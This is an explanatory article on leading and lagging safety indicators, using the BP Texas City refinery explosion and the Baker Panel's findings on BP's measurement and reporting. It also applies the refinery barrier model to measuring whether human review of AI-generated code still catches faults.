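# Leading and lagging safety indicators in the process industries, and what they teach about measuring human oversight of AI

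## Personal safety, process safety and the two kinds of indicator

A safety indicator is a number that an organisation tracks to judge how well it is preventing accidents. Process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals and gas processing, run plants that hold large amounts of flammable or toxic material. Their managers use two kinds of indicator. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened. A leading indicator shows whether the equipment and routines that prevent failures are still working.

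The distinction matters because a plant can look safe on one set of numbers while becoming dangerous. The best-known case is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

### Two kinds of safety

After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The panel's report distinguishes two kinds of risk at a refinery.

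Personal safety is the prevention of individual workplace injuries such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. For example, a maintenance worker might slip on an oily walkway and break a wrist. The hazard is close to the worker and injures nobody else, and the defences against it are few and simple: a clean floor, decent boots and some training. Workers also control their own protection, at least nominally.

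Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material from industrial plant. A typical accident begins with a loss of containment, an unplanned release of material from the pipes, tanks or vessels meant to hold it. For example, corrosion thins a pipe wall over several years until the pipe splits, and hot hydrocarbon escapes as vapour, which drifts to a flame and ignites. The people killed may never have gone near the pipe, and some may live outside the site.

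Personal hazards cause many small harms, while process hazards cause a few large ones. Hundreds of people at a refinery climb ladders, lift things and drive vehicles every day, and a single lapse is often enough to injure one of them. The dangerous material is behind many layers of protection, and usually several have to fail together before it escapes and ignites. Such failures are rare, and the harm they cause depends on how much material escapes and how many people are within reach.

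Because minor injuries are common, companies can measure them well. The usual American measure, the recordable injury rate, is the number of injuries and illnesses that meet the reporting rules of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, for every 200,000 hours worked. That is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A site with 1,000 employees that records ten injuries has a rate of 1.0. If it records seven the next year, the rate falls to 0.7, and managers can chart the improvement. The same site will probably have had no major explosion in those two years or the ten before them, so a count of explosions gives managers very little guidance. The recordable injury rate also gives every case the same weight, so a worker's death in a fire adds no more to it than a cut that needs stitches.

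The Baker Panel concluded that an effective personal safety system does not ensure an effective process safety system. There is still a reasonable argument for reading the injury rate as a sign of safety in general, because a company that takes care over ladders presumably takes care over pressure vessels too. The Panel accepted part of this argument, since it believed that most accidents of both kinds result from deficiencies in the systems a site uses to prevent them. But different systems prevent the two kinds of accident. Training people to hold the handrail, for example, does not stop a pipe wall from thinning. The safety centre of IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, advises in its guidance that nobody can infer from a lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work, whether a process safety problem is developing.

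### Barriers, and why weak ones go unnoticed

A barrier is equipment, a procedure or a human check meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident (called a "risk control system" in British guidance). For example, several barriers can protect a vessel that could burst if the pressure inside it rose too high. An operator watches the pressure. An alarm sounds if the operator misses a rise, and an automatic system shuts the unit down if nobody responds to the alarm. The last barrier is a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens by itself above a set pressure and lets the contents out to a safe place.

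*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains major accidents with a model from the psychologist James Reason. In this model, every barrier has holes, and an accident happens when holes in several barriers line up. The guide adds that a bad enough failure in a single critical barrier can be sufficient. The holes grow as valves corrode, alarms drift out of adjustment, and experienced operators leave and their successors learn a shortened version of the procedure. According to HSE, all systems deteriorate if nobody checks them, and the failures discovered after a major accident often surprise senior managers who believed that the controls worked.

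An invented example shows how long this can go on. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously ten times a year, that three barriers stand between such a rise and a burst, and that each barrier fails, independently of the others, on one occasion in 20. All three then fail together on one occasion in 8,000, or once in 800 years. If neglect wears each barrier down until it fails on one occasion in five, all three fail together on one occasion in 125, or once in 12.5 years. The risk is now 64 times as high, but the chance of getting through the next five years without a burst is still about two in three. Real barriers are rarely independent. The same budget cut or exhausted crew can weaken all of them at once, which usually makes the true risk higher than this calculation suggests.

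The Baker Panel warned that a long period with a clean record can itself make a plant less safe, though the people running this plant would see five such years as evidence that all was well. People can lose their appreciation of how the safety systems were supposed to work, controls can decay, and departures from procedure can come to seem normal. "People can forget to be afraid," the panel wrote. Luck also makes the record a less reliable measure of safety because, as HSE points out, often only chance determines whether a failed control leads to a minor event or a catastrophe.

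### Leading and lagging indicators

A relief valve may sit shut for years. A working valve looks the same from the outside as one that has rusted shut, so sites test their valves on a schedule. The percentage of relief valves overdue for testing is a leading indicator, because it can rise, and somebody can act on it, before any valve fails. The number of relief valves that failed to open when the pressure rose is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after a barrier has failed.

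In HSE's definitions, a leading indicator requires a routine, systematic check that people are carrying out key activities as intended, and a lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome has failed or that the site has not achieved it. The lagging kind does not need an accident. If a relief valve sticks and an operator saves the situation by shutting the unit down by hand, nobody gets hurt and nothing spills, but the failure still counts, because the barrier did not do its job. (A valve that fails on the test bench is harder to place, and specialists dispute where leading ends and lagging begins.)

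Both kinds have weaknesses. A lagging indicator prompts a repair only after something has gone wrong. The largest accidents are also infrequent and often have unrelated causes, so the Baker Panel thought that past ones had limited value for predicting the next. A leading indicator measures something that people believe to be a precursor of accidents, but they may be wrong. Equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. The Panel called leading indicators useful but "not absolutely predictive".

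According to IChemE, leading metrics give managers a chance to deal with developments early, but they do not predict the future any more than lagging ones do. This is in slight tension with HSE's promise of early warning, but the two positions are compatible. As the share of valve tests that are overdue grows, staff know less about whether the valves work. Managers can act on that even though the metric does not predict that any particular valve will stick.

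HSE recommends using one leading and one lagging indicator for the same barrier so that each checks the other, and calls this dual assurance. If every test is done on time but valves still stick in service, the tests are probably looking for the wrong thing or are too infrequent. The site may have been lucky if tests are badly overdue but no valve has stuck. HSE says audits are no substitute for these indicators, because they can happen too rarely to catch rapid change and may establish only that the right system is in place, without showing whether it works.

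### Human review as a barrier

Organisations that use AI systems have a similar measurement problem. For example, an AI system writes software and a person reads it before it goes into service. This is human review, in which people check AI-produced work before or after it is used. In refinery terms, the review is a barrier and the hazard is a fault in the work. The barrier's effectiveness depends on the detection rate, the share of faulty items that reviewers identify as faulty. A fault that passes review and reaches use is an escaped error.

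The volume of work to check is growing fast, and the best figures come from software. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts Claude's share of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own and counts lines of code. By the same measure, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. But the quantity is what makes the reviewer's job difficult. If reading time had stayed the same, code that got an hour's attention in 2024 would now get seven and a half minutes.

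Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company examined past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them. All of those bugs were escaped errors, meaning they had got through whatever checks existed at the time.

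Other software developers face the same growth. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can inspect before it is merged.

Data on whether inspection still finds faults is much scarcer. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study of more than 700 software companies by the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After coding agents arrived, the amount of code rose by 30% on average, and the share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%. Reviewers demanded changes to nearly twice the share of requests as before, and comments per request rose by 35%. The reviewers may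 have been alert, or the code may have contained more faults, in which case more may also have got past them.

GitHub's acceptance figures are also hard to interpret. They appear in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese trade-press account of GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). In February 2026 developers merged 83% of agent-involved pull requests within two weeks. By September they merged 90%, while the share for other pull requests stayed at about 86%. Either better agents or tired reviewers would produce that rise. An approval looks the same whether the reviewer read every line or none, much as a stuck relief valve looks like a working one.

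*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. In 47% of cases, the organisation relied on coding agents to review code they had written themselves. A company that sells AI review tools sponsored the survey, so its results call for some caution. Confidence is also a poor substitute for the detection rate, because people miss faults even in code they feel sure about.

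Indicators designed for refineries might also show that human review is failing before a serious failure does. HSE's guide states that its model can serve any enterprise that needs a high level of assurance that its systems continue to operate as intended, although the worked example is a major-hazard site. Like a relief valve, human review can stop working without any outward sign. But a relief valve has a set pressure, and a test bench can show whether it opens there. A reviewer has no such specification, and the faults the reviewer has to catch may change each time a new model writes the code.

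## Texas City before 2005: injury rates improved while the plant deteriorated

Texas City was BP's largest and most complex refinery. In the years before the explosion, its managers watched the injury rate closely, and by that measure the site was doing well. They also had figures for leaks, accident costs and overdue inspections, and most of those were getting worse.

### The explosion of 23 March 2005

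The accident happened while operators were restarting the isomerisation unit, which raises the octane of gasoline. They were pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot distillation tower, where the liquid was normally six and a half feet deep. A valve at the bottom should have let liquid drain to storage as more came in, but it stayed shut for over three hours, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) news release *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007).

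The operator at the control board had no reliable way to see the liquid level rising in the tower. The level transmitter, which sends the reading to the control room, showed less than nine feet and falling. It had been calibrated from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. By 1 p.m. the true level was 158 feet. One high-level alarm had come on in the early morning, but a second never sounded. Dirt had also made the glass gauge on the tower unreadable, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's public meeting slides, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007).

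Soon afterwards the tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and 51,900 gallons left the tower in just over six minutes. The liquid flowed towards a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such discharges. The drum's stack opened straight to the air. Many refineries send these discharges to a flare, which burns them in a controlled flame, and the CSB concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Without one, about 7,600 gallons, nearly a full tanker truck, shot out of the stack in under two minutes. A diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum ignited the vapour.

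All 15 people killed and most of the 180 injured were in or around work trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. Nobody had cleared the trailers before the restart, although startup is one of the most hazardous operations at a refinery.

Several barriers against an overfilled tower were already missing or broken that morning. The CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, told Congress that six key alarms, instruments and controls were out of order (*Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, 2007). The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level. The relief valves opened, but the drum they discharged into was too small. A defect like the transmitter's can last for years without causing a recorded injury.

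### Why the injury rate barely registers the risk of an explosion

The formula for the recordable injury rate is short:

recordable injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Suppose that a refinery's workforce puts in 4 million hours a year, roughly 2,000 full-time jobs, and has 20 recordable injuries. The rate is 20 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.0, and each injury contributes 0.05. If an explosion injured another 100 people, it would raise that year's rate from 1.0 to 6.0.

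Before the explosion happens, its risk barely affects the injury rate. If the chance of the explosion is 0.1% a year, it adds 0.005 to the rate on average over many years. If neglect raises the chance to 1%, it adds 0.05. The explosion is then ten times as likely, but the expected rate has risen by only 0.045, slightly less than one sprained wrist would add. Managers see only the recorded rate, and in 99 years out of 100 there is no explosion, so that rate is the same as it would have been with the plant in perfect order.

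A modest improvement in personal safety will hide a change of that size, and so will chance. If the site prevents three of its 20 injuries, the rate drops to 0.85 and managers can announce a 15% improvement, though those three injuries may have been cuts and strains. If the explosion would also kill 15 people, the expected number of deaths from it has meanwhile risen from 0.015 to 0.15 a year.

The effect is even weaker in company-wide figures. BP's *Health & Safety Data homepage* lists 1,513 recordable injuries across the group in 2004. If all 195 people killed or injured at Texas City had counted as recordable cases, the accident, the worst at an American workplace since 1990, would have raised that total by about 13%. A board that followed only the group total might have seen such a year as a mild setback.

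Merritt told Congress that OSHA had also used injury rates for years to focus its inspections. That makes sense for preventing falls and cuts, but it meant that a refinery with few injuries was less likely to attract inspectors' attention, whatever the condition of its pipes.

### The injury record and the plant record

In July 2004 the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business visited Texas City to review its progress. The site's presentation to him reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate, according to the CSB, which gives no figure. Bill Hoyle, a retired CSB investigations manager, later recalled in Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that the site had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme and infrastructure were "in shambles". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's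 safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

Injuries also fell across the company, from 2,726 recorded cases in 2000 to 1,513 in 2004, a drop of 44%. The real improvement was probably smaller, because BP included illnesses before 2003, and a raw count also falls when people work fewer hours. But the count fell by 6% between 2003 and 2004 under the same definition. The blog post *BP Kills More Than Any Other Refining* (May 2005) quotes BP's website as saying that the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for a day or more fell by over 10% in 2004, to 0.08 per 200,000 hours, which beat the company's target.

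BP was not unusual. Oil & Gas Journal's *US refiners, petchem producers improve safety performance in 2004* covers an industry survey in which 36 of 246 refineries and petrochemical plants had no recordable cases in 2004, compared with 27 of 238 the year before. In the headline, better "safety performance" means fewer injuries, which was how much of the industry used the phrase.

The same blog post quotes Glenn Erwin, a former Texas City worker who monitored refinery safety for the union. He objected early on that BP officials might have focused so much on the safety of individual workers that they missed problems in the system as a whole. Erwin later sat on the Baker Panel, which obtained the figures needed to test his objection.

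The table below compares BP's worldwide injury count with the Texas City data that the company gave to the Baker Panel. The 2002 injury figure still includes illnesses.

| Measure | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries, BP worldwide | 2,012 | 1,604 | 1,513 |
| Reported losses of containment, Texas City | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections at Texas City: pressure vessels | not available | 548 | 696 |
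| Overdue inspections at Texas City: storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| Overdue inspections at Texas City: points on pipe walls | not available | 519 | 487 |
| Overdue inspections at Texas City: relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |
| All overdue inspections, Texas City | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Losses of containment rose by 52% in two years, and by 2004 the site was reporting about five every three days. The count treats small and large leaks alike, so it cannot show how much more material was escaping. It still measures the danger much more directly than an injury count does.

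Accident costs were also rising. In August 2004, a month after the "best ever" presentation, the site's process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for $136 million of BP's refining process safety losses in the year to date, over 90% of the total for all the group's refineries. The site's share over five years was 45%, and it had not doubled in size, so size alone does not explain the change, though one bad accident can distort a part-year figure.

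In March 2004 a furnace outlet pipe burst, and the fire did $30 million of damage. The CSB reports that the site had found thinning pipe during a maintenance shutdown and restarted the unit without repairing it. The fire killed nobody, and if nobody needed more than first aid, it added nothing to the recordable injury rate. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower, which added one case. The "best ever" figure followed in July. In September hot water and steam burned three workers as they opened a pipe, and two of them died.

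Other measures of the plant's condition are consistent with the release count. In a 2003 maintenance assessment, the part of the refinery that contained the isomerisation unit scored below the minimum acceptable level on 22 of 24 elements. A BP audit that September found personal safety strong and the condition of the infrastructure and assets "poor". The refinery's mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment is fit to run, fell between 2002 and 2004. In benchmarking by the consultancy Solomon, the site then ranked 79th of 82 refineries nationally and last of 29 on the Gulf Coast.

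Maintenance spending was a more confusing indicator. The total rose by 33% in 2003–2004, but the CSB found that a significant part of the increase came from unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures, so the rise did not necessarily mean that the plant was better maintained. Benchmarking showed that the site spent more on maintenance than comparable refineries, and its managers responded by setting a goal of cutting that spending by 25%.

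### Overdue inspections moved in both directions

The inspection figures, the only leading indicators in the table, require more careful interpretation than the release count. Between 2003 and 2004, overdue inspections of pressure vessels rose by 27%, from 548 to 696, while overdue inspections of relief valves fell by more than half, from 565 to 263. The backlog of pipe wall thickness measurements, which inspectors take at fixed points, shrank slightly. The backlog for storage tanks jumped from 9 to 342, perhaps because many deadlines passed at once or the counting method changed.

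The total number of overdue inspections rose by 9%, but that total counts an overdue tank the same as an overdue spot on a pipe, although the consequences of neglecting them may be very different. The trend also depends on the starting year. A manager who wanted reassurance could have found it in accurate figures, because the total had been 8,050 in 2000 and a chart starting then would have shown a fall of 78% by the end of 2004. A chart of only the last year would have shown an increase.

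The relief-valve figures may reflect a real improvement. However, the CSB also found that the maintenance system let people close work orders for repairs that nobody had done. This does not prove that the inspection counts were wrong, but it makes any record of completed work less reliable.

Even accurate counts would have missed much of what went wrong on 23 March. The table's four categories (vessels, tanks, pipes and relief valves) cover equipment that contains material or relieves pressure, but not the instruments operators use to monitor what is happening inside. According to the CSB's slides, the level transmitter was not on the refinery's list of critical equipment. It showed a falling level while the tower was filling, and would still have done so if the refinery had cleared every overdue item in the table.

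The tower's relief valves opened on the day of the explosion, but they discharged into an undersized drum and an open stack. Federal rules required BP to study whether the relief system could handle such a discharge, and that study was 13 years overdue. Even if someone had added it to the backlog of 1,788, the total would have risen by less than a tenth of one per cent.

The inspection backlog is still a useful measure. The Baker Panel pointed out that any overdue safety-critical item can mean that a site is not managing a particular hazard well, even if it has inspected nearly everything else on time. But the backlog numbers cannot be used as a single measure of the whole plant. Somebody has to interpret them in relation to the specific equipment they cover and ask which equipment is missing from the list.

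### Were there more leaks, or only more reports?

The release figures count only reported losses of containment, so they could have risen because staff were encouraged to report more, even if the plant was no leakier than before. BP had some reason to look harder, since its safety staff proposed in mid-2003 that the company track losses of containment as a new metric. If the true number was 800 a year throughout, and staff reported half of them in 2002 and three-quarters in 2004, the counts would have been 400 and 600, very close to the actual series.

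The strongest evidence against this comes from the tower that later overflowed. The CSB reviewed the computer records of its startups in the five years before the explosion. In over three-quarters of them, the liquid had risen above the range that the level transmitter could measure. The agency's slides list 19 startups from 2000 to 2005, so this happened in at least 15. In nearly half of the startups, the liquid stayed out of range for more than an hour. Operations staff had not reported these episodes, managers had not looked for them in the computer records, and BP had not investigated any of them.

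BP's databases also omitted three of eight earlier incidents involving the blowdown drum and listed the other five as environmental releases. These incidents released flammable vapour from the same equipment that failed in 2005, so they are more relevant to the disputed statistic than the tower levels are.

Fear explains some of the underreporting. The site's own 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. BP's investigators had warned after the March 2004 fire that the refinery's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. But the high tower levels probably also went unreported because operators considered them normal. They kept extra liquid in the tower because losing the flow could damage a connected furnace. This had worked before, and nobody treated the startups as abnormal.

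This evidence doesn't fully answer the objection. It shows that reporting was poor, but reporting could still have been improving, which is all the objection requires. A leak is also easier to notice than a high level inside a steel tower, so staff might have become better at reporting leaks while still ignoring levels. We can't tell from these figures how much of the 52% came from additional leaks.

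Better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole record, however. It could not have caused a furnace pipe to burst or put the refinery near the bottom of a national ranking for mechanical availability, and it is unlikely to account for the $136 million in losses. These measures have their own flaws, but they do not depend on how completely releases were reported, and they also indicate that the plant was deteriorating. If reporting was incomplete in 2004, the true number of releases that year was higher than 607, which was a reason to investigate the plant even if the trend was uncertain.

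There was at least as much reason to doubt the injury rate. Employees told consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 that they felt blamed when they got hurt, and workers who expect blame may not report minor injuries, which lowers the recorded rate. Managers also had an interest in a low rate because, as Merritt told Congress, the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in their pay plans. Nobody has shown that concealment produced the "best ever" result, and the industry-wide fall in injuries suggests that much of the improvement was real. But pressure to stay silent would lower both the injury count and the release count, so it cannot explain why the release count rose.

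BP's head of health and safety for refining told the CSB that the company's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because personal injury rates had improved.

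## What the Baker Panel found about BP's measurement and reporting

Safety figures from Texas City went through three stages before reaching the executives who decided against intervening there. Someone at the refinery collected the figures, managers chose which ones to report, and staff combined those with figures from other sites. The Baker Panel found problems at every stage.

### The Panel's charge and methods

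In August 2005 the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review, because two further serious incidents had occurred at the Texas City refinery since the explosion. BP agreed the same day and named eleven panel members in October. They included chemical engineers, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, an aviation psychologist and a software safety specialist.

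BP asked the Baker Panel to assess safety culture, safety management systems and corporate oversight of both at its five US refineries: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington state, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or duplicate the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. Its findings therefore describe how BP managed process safety in general, and do not establish why the tower overflowed.

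The Panel visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed workers and managers, surveyed the workforce and read internal documents. It also hired technical consultants to inspect samples of equipment and records at each site. The samples could show that a refinery had a backlog of inspections, but not how large the backlog was. The Panel had no direct contact with BP's board, so it judged the board from committee papers, extracts from minutes, a presentation by the corporate secretary and interviews with executives.

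### How the refineries counted

BP's refineries counted overdue inspections differently. A piping system can include hundreds or even thousands of points where inspectors measure the thickness of the pipe wall. Toledo counted the overdue points, while Carson counted the overdue systems. At the end of 2005 Toledo reported 1,803 overdue points and Carson reported 363 overdue systems, so Toledo's backlog looked about five times as large. But if each of those systems had 50 overdue points, Carson's backlog would have been about ten times as large as Toledo's.

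Whiting counted overdue inspections both by system and by point. Between the end of 2003 and the end of 2004, overdue systems nearly doubled, from 442 to 881, while overdue points fell by 12%, from 68,164 to 60,030. Depending on the count, a manager could have shown that inspection of the same pipes was getting much worse or slightly better. The refinery's reported total for 2004, 945 overdue inspections, included the systems but not the points.

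BP also gave the Panel inconsistent piping data for Whiting three times before supplying a corrected set in December 2006, which showed a smaller backlog. BP explained that the count from the refinery's maintenance database had been wrong. The Panel accepted that the new data might be more accurate, but it doubted that BP had an effective way of monitoring inspections if it discovered such errors only after an outside body asked.

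The Panel questioned BP's data for the Cherry Point refinery, which showed no overdue inspections at the end of any year from 2000 to 2004 and only five at the end of 2005. In July 2002 BP's own auditors had found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels past their inspection dates. The refinery could have cleared all 207 by December, but the Panel's consultants later found overdue vessels and pipes there as well. They also judged that the site tested its relief valves too rarely. The backlog would not show this, because a valve becomes overdue only when its deadline passes. A site can shrink its backlog by allowing ten years between tests instead of five, but its staff will then know less about the valves.

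### Near misses that nobody reported

BP defined a near miss as an undesired event that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances. The Carson refinery reported an average of 36 near misses a year, Toledo 48 and Cherry Point 295. The Panel divided each refinery's near misses by its major incidents, which BP defined to include deaths, multiple serious injuries and large economic losses. Carson had 36 near misses per major incident and Cherry Point had 1,770. The Panel took this spread as a sign that some refineries were failing to detect or report near misses.

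This comparison is weaker than it looks. Cherry Point had one major incident in six years, so a second would have halved its ratio. The Panel thought it unlikely that Cherry Point had more than 35 times as many near misses as Carson or Toledo, but that figure compares the refineries' ratios, and Cherry Point reported only six to eight times as many near misses.

The figures for "high potential" incidents are better evidence of underreporting. These were incidents or near misses whose most serious probable outcome was a major incident. A refinery should normally have more of these than major incidents, because luck or a working barrier often prevents the worst outcome. Yet from 2000 to 2005, Texas City reported five high potential incidents and 14 major ones, and Whiting reported nine high potential incidents and 18 major ones. In the first three of those years, Whiting had ten major incidents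 and reported no high potential ones.

In the Panel's survey, 56% of maintenance technicians and 47% of operators at Texas City agreed, or tended to agree, that workers did not bother to report minor process-related incidents and near misses. At Cherry Point, 40% of technicians agreed, but only 3% of operations managers did. The managers there, who read the reports, had much more confidence in them than many of the technicians who were supposed to write them.

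The Panel suggested several reasons. Some workers feared blame, and others found the reporting software difficult. Some did not know enough about the hazards to recognise how close they had come to an accident. In an email, a Toledo employee described a small fire as a "minimal impact, non-event type of fire", the kind staff had seen many times. The employee did not know whether anyone had entered it in the reporting system.

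Near-miss reports at Texas City rose from 701 in 2002 to 1,801 in 2004, much faster than reported releases did. This gives some support to the idea that staff were becoming more willing to report, but a deteriorating plant would also have produced more near misses.

### Which figures went into the reports

BP's refineries had data on releases and inspections, but managers put little of it in the main safety reports. The table sorts the measures that BP tracked in three reports for 2005, from the refining business up to the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee.

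| Report for 2005 | Injuries and driving | Spills and releases | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining business | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Refining and Marketing segment | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Board committee | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The Baker Panel classed the refining report's four remaining measures as environmental. One of them was the number of oil spills larger than one barrel, which the Panel treated as relevant to process safety when it appeared in the segment's report. The refining report therefore contained slightly more information about releases than the Panel recognized. But a count of oil spills would not include a release of flammable gas, and none of the three reports tracked overdue inspections.

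These reports cover the year of the explosion, and BP dated the board committee's version July 2006. BP's June 2005 "Safety Position" paper still followed its earlier practice. It discussed death and injury rates across the company and at the US refineries but gave no past figures for process safety.

Even managers who wanted better measures had trouble getting the data. The operations manager at Texas City drew up her own list of process safety measures in 2005. She told the Panel that she and her staff had to call or email each unit's superintendent for the data because the refinery had no adequate information system.

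### How adding figures together hid the worst refineries

Each refinery manager wrote an annual assurance report on health, safety, security and the environment. The refining business combined these into one report on its worldwide operations and sent it to the head of the Refining and Marketing segment. The segment reported to BP's group chief executive, and group staff wrote a summary for the board committee. By the time the information reached the segment, it no longer included separate results for each refinery.

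The inspection data that BP later gave the Panel show what such a summary can conceal. Suppose that somebody had added up the overdue inspections at all five US refineries:

| Refinery | End of 2003 | End of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 746 | 431 |
| Cherry Point | 0 | 0 |
| Texas City | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Toledo | 5,644 | 996 |
| Whiting | 510 | 945 |
| Total | 8,541 | 4,160 |

The total backlog fell by 51%, even though the backlog grew by 9% at Texas City and by 85% at Whiting. Almost all of the fall came from Toledo, where many overdue measurement points on pipes disappeared from the count. The total also mixes individual measurement points with whole piping systems, so it has no clear meaning. An executive who saw only the total would have had no reason to ask about Texas City.

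In its report to the board committee for 2003, BP credited new risk management plans with reducing major incidents involving the integrity of plant and equipment from 63 to 37, and high potential incidents from 477 to 402. The Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent to measure performance by comparing two years. This objection is not decisive, because a fall from 63 to 37 is larger than chance would usually produce if the incidents were independent. But the numbers covered the whole of BP, and the Panel had found that the refineries were probably missing many high potential incidents. At Texas City, major incidents of all kinds stayed at two in 2003 and rose to five in 2004.

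### The measures that BP promised to monitor

In mid-2003 BP's group safety staff told the board committee that they would monitor two new measures: the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue, which is a leading indicator, and the number of losses of containment, which is a lagging one. Both were sensible choices.

The next annual report to the committee contained neither promised measure. It used injury rates to describe personal safety, and the totals for major and high potential incidents to describe the condition of plant and equipment. The Panel found no discussion of BP's performance on either measure in any later annual report it reviewed, up to the one for 2005.

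The committee had received some warnings. The report for 2001 described process equipment failure as a continuing high risk for the company, and the report for 2003 mentioned the furnace fire at Texas City in March 2004. Management proposed remedies each year, including new standards for process safety, but the committee had no regular measurements that could show whether the remedies were working. BP's auditors kept finding that parts of the company did not follow the standards.

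The Panel concluded that BP's executives either had not received data that suggested problems at particular refineries or had not responded to it effectively, but it did not determine which. Better reporting would address the first failure, but would do little for executives who had seen the data and not understood it. The Panel also found that executives and refining managers had failed to put an effective process safety system in place, and that the board had not made sure they did.

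### Incentives and unfinished repairs

BP did not include releases or overdue inspections in the performance contracts that set its managers' goals. The injury rate did affect their pay, as Merritt had told Congress. A refinery manager who had to choose between preventing minor injuries and clearing a backlog of vessel inspections could expect to be judged mainly on the injuries.

Many of the corrections the refineries had promised were also late. After an audit, hazard study or accident investigation, a refinery records each correction it intends to make as an "action item" with a deadline. In mid-2005 BP's refining business had 2,378 open action items, and almost 32% of them were overdue. That August, the company's internal auditors reported that there appeared to be "little consequence for failure to close actions".

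The share of action items closed on time is a common leading indicator, but people can improve it without repairing anything. The Cherry Point refinery closed an item about testing its fire water systems after a 2002 audit. Auditors returned in 2005 and found no tests. They wrote that the item had been "closed with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". The Panel's consultants found that the Carson refinery closed items from its compliance audits when it had made a plan, before anyone had carried it out.

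Deadlines can make the indicator look better too. BP's 2005 audit of Carson found about 200 open items from one type of hazard study. Only three (about 1.5%) were overdue, even though some of the open items were more than eight years old.

The Panel believed this happened partly because nobody independent of the refinery checked that the work was complete. The next audit could be three years away. When auditors returned, they often found the same problems, because refineries had cleared overdue inspections without correcting what had caused the backlog.

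### Grangemouth and later warnings

BP had already learned that injury rates could be misleading. Within two weeks in May and June 2000, its petrochemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire. Nobody was killed or seriously injured, which HSE attributed to luck.

HSE investigated with the Scottish environmental regulator and found that BP had not adequately measured the potential for a major accident. The company had drawn incorrect conclusions from the rate of injuries that kept people off work, and it lacked indicators for loss of containment. BP accepted the point at the time, telling HSE that injury measures could obscure other factors and create "a false sense of security" if the trend was improving.

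BP acted on some of what it had learned. A task force made more than 800 recommendations for Grangemouth, and the company introduced a group standard for process safety. But the Panel found no systematic and sustained effort to apply the lessons at the US refineries. A senior manager who had worked at another British refinery recalled that most of the lessons received there concerned only one of the three incidents. The Panel thought attention might have faded because nobody had died. It did not claim that a better response would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

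The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also lists several warnings from Texas City itself among the reports to which BP responded ineffectively between 2002 and 2005. A 2002 study warned of an impending major incident at the site, and a list of key risks for 2005 included the words "Texas City kills someone". In the survey by the consultancy Telos, respondents complained of being blamed for their injuries. None of these warnings gave managers a number they could easily compare with the improving injury rate.

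### What the Panel recommended

The Baker Panel made ten recommendations in January 2007. It told BP to develop an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety and to have a reasonable version in use within six months. It also told BP to set minimum targets for each indicator and review its value at least every two years. The Panel warned that a long search for a perfect set would probably do more harm than good.

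The panel proposed a temporary lagging indicator, an index of all fires, explosions, hazardous releases and injuries from process incidents. The index would adjust for refinery size and workers' exposure to the risks, so that BP could compare sites. BP was to replace it once the industry agreed on common indicators, which the CSB also wanted.

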